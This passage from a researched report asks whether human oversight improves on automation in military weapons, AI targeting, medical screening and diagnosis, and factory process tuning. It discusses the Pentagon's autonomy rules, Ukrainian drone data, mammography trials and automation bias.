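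Even so, a human checker who rarely helps could be worth having in nuclear warning. If a false alarm would otherwise start a war that kills 100 million people, a checker who stops one such alarm in a hundred saves an average of a million lives per alarm. This assumes that the checker doesn't create new false alarms, which people under stress can do, as the Vincennes crew showed.

### Piloted and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

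The war in Ukraine provides far more attacks to study, because both sides use drones in huge numbers. A common type carries explosives and a camera, and its pilot steers by watching the video on a headset. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, so a jammer can break the connection. The connection is often weakest just before impact, when the drone is close to enemy jammers and low enough for hills or buildings to block the signal.

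Automated final guidance lets the drone finish the attack without a connection to the pilot. The pilot chooses the target, flies the drone towards it and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the target's image from frame to frame and steers the drone the rest of the way. If the signal has gone, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks into view.

In the most quoted comparison, Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need nearly seven piloted drones for each hit, but fewer than two self-guiding ones. These figures are estimates, not results from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

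Other figures for piloted drones vary widely. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025) of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60–80% failed to reach their target, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. Their estimate draws on research in Ukraine and covers more than one unit. Jakub Jajcay (2025), who served in a Ukrainian drone team, counted hits in 43% of his own team's flights. The figure fell to 20–30% when he included missions the team had to turn down because of problems such as bad weather or jamming.

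The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the baseline. A self-guiding drone that hits 75% of the time is five times as successful as a piloted drone that hits 15% of the time, but less than twice as successful as one that hits at Jajcay's rate of 43%. Units might also give the new drones to their best pilots or use them against targets that stand out, such as vehicles, which could raise the hit rate. All these figures are from 2025, and jamming and guidance software change quickly.

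Automation probably improves accuracy under heavy jamming, because a piloted drone that loses its signal is likely to miss. However, in these figures a drone scores a hit if it strikes what the pilot marked, even if the pilot marked the wrong thing. The figures are evidence for automating the steering, but they don't show whether a machine should select the target.

Both armies also avoid jamming while keeping the pilot, by using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable to carry video and commands without radio. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag, but it lets a person steer until impact. An army under intense pressure has therefore found it worth investing in keeping pilots connected as well as in replacing them.

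### Choosing the target on the ground

People may have more to offer when choosing targets in ground combat. Ramos (2026) argues this in *We Shot the Wrong People*, even though he once chose wrongly himself. In August 2009, he led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long battle in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He gave permission to fire, and his men hit two other Rangers, who survived.

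Ramos thinks AI might have prevented this by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions. But he would keep the decision with a person, because a soldier on a ruined street has to infer what people intend, such as whether a figure at a window is hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He argues that more data and computing power won't give machines this judgment, and that autonomous weapons are better suited to uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitudes.

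The distinction between cluttered and uncluttered places is useful, and Hawley makes a similar one between Safeguard and Patriot. But the sky isn't always simple. Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile, and the Vincennes crew mistook Flight 655 for a military aircraft. The F-18 was lost after radar interference produced a false missile track. Ramos's claim that machines can't learn to judge intent is a prediction about technology, and his own experience doesn't test it. No machine was making the decision that day, and the human commander had several apparently independent sources that agreed.

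### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the revision left the directive's core unchanged.

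A weapon may select and attack targets without further human action if it meets the directive's standards and passes a special review, so the phrase doesn't require someone to approve every shot. The "appropriate" judgment could come from an operator who watches a target until impact, or from a commander who decides where to send a weapon, what it may attack and for how long, and then loses contact with it.

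British and NATO wording leaves similar room for interpretation. Britain's Ministry of Defence refers to "meaningful human control" in its wider doctrine, and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The problem with such wording had already appeared with Patriot. Hawley writes that air defences had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and that officials considered it met if there was a "warm body" at the controls.

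Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is. Before the 2023 revision, FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that no part of the Pentagon had ever triggered the full process. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the directive, confirmed this. After the revision, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. The directive may have discouraged developers from proposing dangerous weapons, or developers may have designed weapons to avoid the review.

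In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities, which goes further than the directive. That can't be true in the sense used here, since Patriot in automatic mode fires without waiting for anyone. The official may have meant only that a person is involved somewhere. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people still don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

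### The revision that hasn't appeared

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. It may have finished the revision without releasing it, but there is no public evidence of how the revision changes the rules on human judgment.

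The memorandum orders the government to speed up its use of AI and remove unnecessary barriers. The new directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", and military AI must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A person on the loop could satisfy this definition. The memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each attack, but it doesn't repeal the 2012 wording either.

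It also aims to stop companies from being able to disable or restrict AI that the military depends on. This follows a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let it use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In February and March the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

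In the dispute, a supplier tried to keep people involved in a decision, despite considerable harm to its own interests, and the customer resisted. But they were arguing about what the Pentagon might do later. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the US military was using Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

### The Minab school strike

The US military does use such models to help plan attacks, a use that the directive's rules on weapons weren't written to cover. A computer could propose a target, an officer could approve it and a crew could launch an ordinary missile. The attack would involve no autonomous weapon, but the computer might have more influence over who dies than Patriot's computer has. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own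 right.

The danger became a public issue after the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab early in the war it began against Iran in 2026. NOTUS reported that the military had labelled the school a military facility because of outdated data. Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

These reports don't establish that AI selected the school. An old label could mislead a human planner just as easily, and the figure of 1,000 attacks describes the whole campaign. The reports also don't establish who checked the target or how. The strike therefore doesn't prove that AI caused the deaths, or that human approval failed because a machine was moving too fast.

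A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds. If each target needed an hour of checking, the military would need at least 84 people working 12-hour shifts. An army could assign that many people, so speed alone doesn't make human review impossible, but a handful of officers would have little time to do more than approve a list.

More time wouldn't have helped a reviewer who consulted the same outdated record. To catch this kind of mistake, the reviewer needs separate information, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone who knows the town. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned more broadly that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

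### Congress and the new command

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the change "big" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The Senate's version would stop the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. It uses the directive's phrase without explaining what that judgment should involve. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, write some of the directive's testing rules into law, and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate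 human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force.

The reporting rule could be the most useful of these for finding out whether people help. A record of incidents would make accidents harder to overlook and let investigators see what the operator knew and when, though it wouldn't provide an error rate by itself. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive and has since left the Pentagon, is less worried about the revision than some senators. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

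The US military may already be giving AI a larger part in choosing targets. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in June that the Pentagon had updated its targeting doctrine and expected AI to play a more important role. Life.ru is a Russian site that receives state funding, and its headline, that the Pentagon will "entrust" target selection to AI, goes further than the article itself. The report is weak evidence that people have given up any targeting decisions, because a larger role for AI could mean anything from sorting photographs for an analyst to choosing what to bomb.

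The Pentagon is also reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Officials have approved its mission and want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise the command, though according to an internal memo, Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

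Human control becomes harder to maintain as each person supervises more weapons, even if nobody sets out to remove it. A pilot can fly one drone carefully, but if the same pilot is responsible for 50, most of them have to act on earlier instructions.

### Removed, moved earlier or left in name only

Rivalry influences the people making these decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth called military AI a "race" in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The presidential memorandum also says that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight.

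Checks on the Pentagon's AI appear to have suffered. For a report published in October, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 approved posts by February. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but human judgment would depend on this kind of monitoring and training to be effective.

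Still, there is little public evidence that rivalry has removed people from American weapons altogether. Patriot came closest, but its automation was driven more by the speed of enemy missiles than by any competing army's decision to automate. The Army's confidence in Patriot after 1991 also led it to use automatic mode where it was unreliable. After Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, commanders gave people more control. If competition always favoured the faster system, it should have prevented that change.

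More often, people now exercise their judgment earlier. An Aegis crew sets the conditions under which the system may fire, a Ukrainian pilot marks a target before the software takes over, and a planner decides what belongs on a target list. This can be better than supervising at the last second because people have time to think and consult each other. It works only while the conditions they assumed still hold, so someone also has to notice when those conditions change.

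In other cases people have exercised judgment in name only. The 2003 crews could refuse to fire, but their training had taught them to trust the system. An officer who approves targets from an old database is in much the same position if nobody provides newer information. How often people reject targets that the machine has wrongly recommended would be a better measure of human judgment than how many people have to approve an attack. The military could test this by secretly adding false targets to exercises.

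## Do doctors improve on medical AI working alone?

A breast screening programme usually learns within a few years whether it was right to send a woman home, whereas an army may never learn whether a crew was right to hold its fire. A missed cancer keeps growing until somebody diagnoses it. Where a national registry records these cancers, researchers can recheck the old scans and count how many a radiologist, an AI program or the two together would have caught.

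Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Two readers catch more cancers than one, but they take twice the time, and experienced readers are scarce. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to use software for some of the reading.

### How to score a screening programme

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 700 of them have breast cancer. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the programme catches, so at 80% it finds 560 and misses 140. Specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly clears, so at 98.5% it recalls about 1,490 of the 99,300 healthy women for tests they didn't need. Because cancer is rare, nearly three-quarters of the women it recalls are healthy.

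A screening programme can't measure its sensitivity at the time of the scan, because nobody yet knows which cancers it missed. Many of these are found later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Some interval cancers were visible on the scan, and others grew afterwards. Their number helps to check claims of better detection. A programme that finds more cancers at screening may only be finding slow ones that would never have caused harm, but a fall in interval cancers suggests it is catching ones that would have.

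### Sweden's MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026). The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

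The AI-supported group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (roughly 82 women) and the standard group had 1.76 (roughly 93), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. But the researchers set out to show only that AI-supported screening was less than 20% worse, and they did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

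*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which radiologists supported by AI did 44% less reading than the comparison group and still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show whether the extra detection saves lives.

Other studies found a smaller benefit. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 of them, covering about a million scans, and found that programmes using AI detected almost exactly as many cancers as those with two human readers. Most of these studies simulated the use of AI on old scans, so MASAI deserves more weight than any one of them. Still, other programmes may see a smaller gain in detection than MASAI did.

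A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, and no group relied on AI alone. The trial therefore shows that a screening programme can run with much less human reading, but not whether the radiologists improved on AI working alone.

### AI with and without a radiologist

A Dutch study, *AI as an independent second reader* (van Winkel, Peters and Janssen, 2025), does include AI working alone. The researchers ran 42,236 mammograms from 2016–2018 through an AI system and used the national cancer registry to see which women developed cancer over about the next four years. They used the original radiologists' decisions to work out how several combinations of readers would have performed. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) gives the sensitivity and specificity of each, and the last column is calculated from the specificity.

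| Who reads the scan | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 46.9% | 97.7% | 2,300 |
| Two radiologists | 51.7% | 97.7% | 2,300 |
| AI alone | 48.6% | 97.8% | 2,200 |
| AI plus one radiologist | 60.2% | 95.8% | 4,200 |

These sensitivities look low compared with Sweden's because the Dutch researchers also counted 187 cancers found in later screening rounds. Some of those may have been too small for anyone to see on the earlier scan.

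In February 2026 the journal corrected the specificity of AI alone, so the 97.8% reported in 2025 isn't exact, but it is probably close. *AI strengthens population breast screening* explains that the researchers set the AI to recall about as many women as a single radiologist. The AI's sensitivity was also nearly the same as a single radiologist's, which implies that its specificity was too.

The radiologist raised sensitivity by 11.6 percentage points over AI alone, but also caused 2,000 more false alarms per 100,000 healthy women. In the study, this meant about 67 more cancers detected and 850 more false alarms, or 12 to 13 false alarms for each extra cancer. Many women might accept that trade, but a programme short of clinic appointments might reject it.

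The simulation had no step for settling disagreements, so it appears to have recalled any woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flagged. That rule increases false alarms, which is why *AI as an independent second reader* calls for an effective arbitration process.

### Moving the threshold

The software gives each scan a score, and the AI's sensitivity of 48.6% depends on the score someone chooses as the threshold for recalling a woman. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

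The team recalled 5.0% of women, while the AI recalled about 2.9% at the threshold used. Part of the team's advantage therefore comes from recalling more women, which the AI could also do alone. A fairer test would lower the AI's threshold until it also recalled 5.0%, then compare how many cancers each found.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of the same version of the software, reports results at two thresholds. Compared with the stricter threshold, the looser one raised sensitivity by 5.1 points, from 58.6% to 63.7%, and lowered specificity by 1.3 points, from 97.8% to 96.5%. At that rate, the Dutch AI could trade 2.0 points of specificity for about 8 points of sensitivity, which would close two-thirds of the gap. The real gain would probably be smaller, because each further cut in the threshold tends to find fewer additional cancers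 and raise more false alarms. The rate may also differ between Danish and Dutch women. So the radiologist probably added something, but possibly only half as much as the table suggests.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, found an even smaller contribution from doctors. According to Sossavi and colleagues, AI alone found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 1.55% of women, while two radiologists found 4.50 and recalled 2.93%. AI with one radiologist found 4.70 and recalled 2.80%. Adding the radiologist to the AI therefore found 27 more cancers per 100,000 women but caused more than 1,200 additional false alarms, or about 45 for each extra cancer. However, the study's human-AI teams sent disputed scans to a meeting of radiologists. If the AI's recalls also went through that meeting, the radiologists were partly responsible for its low recall rate.

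The AI doesn't always do so well. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, it matched the radiologists' sensitivity on a test set with an unusually high share of cancers, but its specificity was 71.5%, compared with their average of 84.5%. Changing the AI's threshold can't fix this, because any reduction in false alarms would also make it miss more cancers.

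Somebody also has to keep the AI's threshold for recalling women right. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's AI on 115,973 old British mammograms. It caught more cancers than the first radiologist, the second radiologist or their final joint decision. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases in London without letting it affect anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first radiologists recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had chosen the threshold using scans from 2016, and the new scans were different enough that it no longer worked well. They reset it after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

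A fully automated programme that nobody monitored would have kept recalling two or three times as many women as a radiologist would. This is a good argument for human oversight, but not for having a radiologist read every scan, because one person watching the recall rate could have spotted the problem.

### Scans that nobody reads

A Spanish trial went further than MASAI by taking radiologists out of most decisions. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) covers 31,301 women screened in Córdoba. Some had ordinary mammograms and others had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays. Under the AI strategy, software labelled low-risk scans as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every scan also went through standard double reading, so no woman's result depended on the software alone.

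The AI cleared 19,917 scans, or 64%, with no human reading, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. This cut readings from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading, but it raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, a larger increase than the researchers had set as acceptable.

Standard reading caught 11 cancers in scans that the AI cleared, about one in every 1,800 of those scans. Most were subtle, and nine were on tomosynthesis scans. Radiologists made nearly 40,000 readings to catch them. If two readings of a scan cost €10, each of these cancers cost about €18,000 to find. A health service might well pay that much, but it might also find more cancers by spending the money elsewhere. Overall, the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, and it found 54 that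 standard reading missed.

For the scans that the AI cleared, the trial comes close to directly comparing full automation with two radiologists. For the other third, it can't separate the radiologists' contribution from the AI's because they worked together. It also couldn't measure interval cancers, since every woman had both kinds of reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers want further study of the legal and safety questions before programmes leave scans unread by radiologists.

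Another way to divide the work is to let the AI decide only when its uncertainty is low. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a simulation on Dutch mammograms in which the software estimated its uncertainty for each scan. It decided alone on the 38% of scans with low uncertainty, and two radiologists read the rest. Cancer detection and recall rates were almost the same as when two radiologists read every scan.

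In that scheme, the AI would make about 19% of recalls without a radiologist seeing the scan. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, says most women would rather have at least one radiologist read their mammogram. A programme might therefore keep a human reader to maintain attendance, even if the reader made no difference to accuracy.

The radiologist's contribution will also shrink if the software keeps improving, but progress on mammograms may have slowed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. The researchers suggest that the accuracy of AI alone may be near a plateau, but one product's upgrade is weak evidence for that,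 especially when AI is advancing so fast elsewhere.

### Diagnosing written cases

In breast screening, a radiologist plus AI can at least sometimes beat AI alone. Experiments in which doctors diagnose patients from written descriptions have been much less encouraging.

The best-known study is the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described earlier, in which physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. The trial doesn't prove that access was useless, because it had only 50 physicians and six cases, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, and the benefit to physicians could have been as large as eight points. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they didn't test these explanations.

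An earlier experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), examined why radiologists can fail to benefit from good AI advice. It varied whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't reliably do so. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless doctors can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

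Later experiments improved how doctors and AI worked together, but the AI still did better alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians and a specially designed AI system each give a diagnosis. The system then summarized where its opinion and the clinician's agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The 2026 dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, described earlier, had a similar result.

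A much larger study, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, or groups of only one kind. Physicians and models tended to make different mistakes, so when the models were wrong, the physicians often had the right answer.

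The difference seems to lie in who or what combines the answers. In the experiments by Goh, Everett and Chanda and their colleagues, a doctor saw the AI's advice and had to decide whether to trust it. In the collectives study, the physicians had diagnosed the cases without seeing the models' answers, and a formula combined their diagnoses with the models', so no doctor could overrule a correct model. The physicians contributed information but could not oversee the outcome, like the stock analysts whose forecasts improved a machine's predictions.

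*Augmentation or erosion?* offers a possible reason why doctors do better with AI on scans than on written cases. A radiologist can check a suspicious mark by looking at that part of the image, but checking a suggested diagnosis for a written case takes almost as much reasoning as making one. A doctor who would have got the case wrong may therefore also struggle to recognise the right answer. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why a very accurate model added so little.

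The five models in the collectives study date from 2023 and 2024. Today's models are far stronger and leave fewer errors for a physician to correct, so the study can't show how much physicians would add now. The written cases used in all these experiments also overstate what AI can do alone, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to write down.

### When the AI misses a cancer

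The Dutch radiologists read their scans years before the AI did, so its answers couldn't influence them. A radiologist who sees the AI's marks while reading may give a less useful second opinion.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment in which Adnan Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. Readers found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they could see its output. They also searched the image less when they had the AI's output, in effect reassured by its failure to mark anything.

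False alarms didn't mislead readers in the same way. In cases where the AI marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% when using it and 21% without it. Experienced readers apparently know that AI raises many false alarms and are ready to dismiss them.

The experiment was small, the readers had little experience of using AI, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors, so the figures don't predict how many cancers a real programme would miss. But if the AI missed 100 cancers like these, an independent reader would catch 71 of them. A reader who had seen the AI's output would catch 39, little more than half as many, for the same salary. A programme could avoid some of this loss by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's.

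The same precaution makes sense with two human readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Training doesn't seem to be a complete solution. All 44 physicians in the trial described earlier, in which flawed AI advice lowered their scores, had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

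### Losing the skill to work alone

Doctors who use AI may also get worse at finding disease without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible adenomas on the video.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres began using it routinely and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it.

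The study had no comparison group, so the decline may reflect different patients in the second period. It also covered too little time to show whether the decline lasts. The results are an early reason for concern that AI damages doctors' skills, but they don't prove it.

Even if the decline is real, patients may still be better off with AI. In one randomised trial, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another from 20.3% to 29.1%. A doctor who always has the software could therefore find more adenomas while becoming less skilled. The danger is that the doctor no longer notices when the software breaks down or misses something. In the reviewer rule's terms, AI would make the doctor and machine together more accurate while lowering q, the doctor's value as a check on the machine.

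These trials don't include AI working alone, because a person has to steer the camera. Endoscopists are therefore safer from full automation than radiologists, even if they get worse at spotting adenomas.

### Errors that no single doctor can see

Hundreds of US hospitals used software from the company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the software missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

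Doctors and nurses had been free to ignore each alert, but they hadn't recognised how bad the system was. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can judge whether that patient has sepsis, but can't easily learn about the patients who triggered no alert or add up results across a hospital.

This is the same problem as the badly set threshold in London, which the researchers caught because they were counting recalls. Part of human oversight in medicine therefore consists of tracking results across many patients, and a hospital can't get that by having a doctor review each decision.

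### Less review as the cases add up

Full automation is already accepted in a few narrow medical tasks. One AI system checks people with diabetes for retinal damage. In a trial of 900 patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and met the US regulator's targets without a specialist checking its results.

Prescribing is a newer case. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

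At first, a physician must approve every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, the patient may already be using the cream when the physician looks at the case, so the review can correct a mistake but not prevent it. By the last stage, most prescriptions are fully automated.

The first 500 cases should reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the AI makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will contain one. The companies in Hendrycks's scenario, described earlier in this report, relax their checks after a clean record, and the Army did something similar with Patriot.

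But Utah has limited the damage that a rare mistake could do. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and the weekly sample continues after the other checks end. When errors do little harm, it can be sensible to stop reviewing every case. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for drugs that can kill. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, where a missed interaction or an outdated dose could do more harm than the wrong acne cream.

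### What pay and liability reward

Replacing the second reader in Dutch breast screening with AI could save several million euros a year, according to Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*. The Netherlands still doesn't use AI in screening. Ritse Mann, who led the Dutch study, says this is because computer systems aren't ready and a national programme is hard to change. In Sweden, where regions run their own screening, AI is already in use. Potential savings evidently aren't enough for automation to replace people if nobody has paid for the change.

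Replacing the second reader with AI also cuts reading time by less than it cuts the number of initial readings. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, but arbitration readings rose by 60% because the AI and the radiologist often disagreed. Total reading time fell by 32%. Any extra recalls also add costs at the clinics that test the women.

Who bears those costs affects how much human reading a hospital will want. A private clinic that earns a fixed fee per scan keeps whatever it saves by dropping a reader, while most of the harm from a missed cancer falls on the patient and whoever pays for her treatment, so the clinic's λ, the share of the loss it bears, is low. A national health service pays for both the screening and the treatment, so it bears more of the loss and has a stronger reason to keep a reader who catches cancers. Paying doctors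 for each visit or reading creates the opposite risk, because they earn more by staying involved whether or not they improve the result.

Liability could raise λ, but for now it mostly gives doctors reasons to worry. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a doctor may be liable for the misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. A cautious doctor might respond by ordering more tests, although nobody has shown that this happens. A hospital might keep requiring a doctor to sign each decision so that somebody else shares the blame, which would preserve the job without ensuring that the doctor checks anything.

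Daniel Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. He advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Hospitals could compare those records with patients' outcomes to find out how often their doctors are right to override the AI.

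## Do people still improve on full automation in factories and control rooms?

A factory that makes a faulty part has to scrap it, repair it or refund the customer. It therefore bears more of the cost of its errors than a clinic that misses a cancer, and it usually discovers them sooner. That makes manufacturing a good place to check whether keeping people in automated work can be profitable when no law requires it.

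### A contest to tune a chip-making machine

The best controlled evidence comes from Lam Research, an American company that sells machines for making computer chips. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues had Lam's engineers compete against algorithms to solve the same problem at the lowest cost.

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide using a plasma, which is an electrically charged gas. A "recipe" sets 11 controls on the etching machine, including its pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. The hole should be straight and about 200 nanometres wide, but a bad recipe might make it bulge or stop too soon. A random recipe had about a one in 33,000 chance of producing a hole that met all six targets.

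Players sent recipes to a simulator instead of etching real wafers, and it returned measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, roughly what Lam pays for a wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the machine. A player who tried 84 recipes in 21 batches would spend $105,000. The player who met all six targets for the least money won.

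Six engineers with PhDs took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The best, a senior engineer, spent $105,000. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress.

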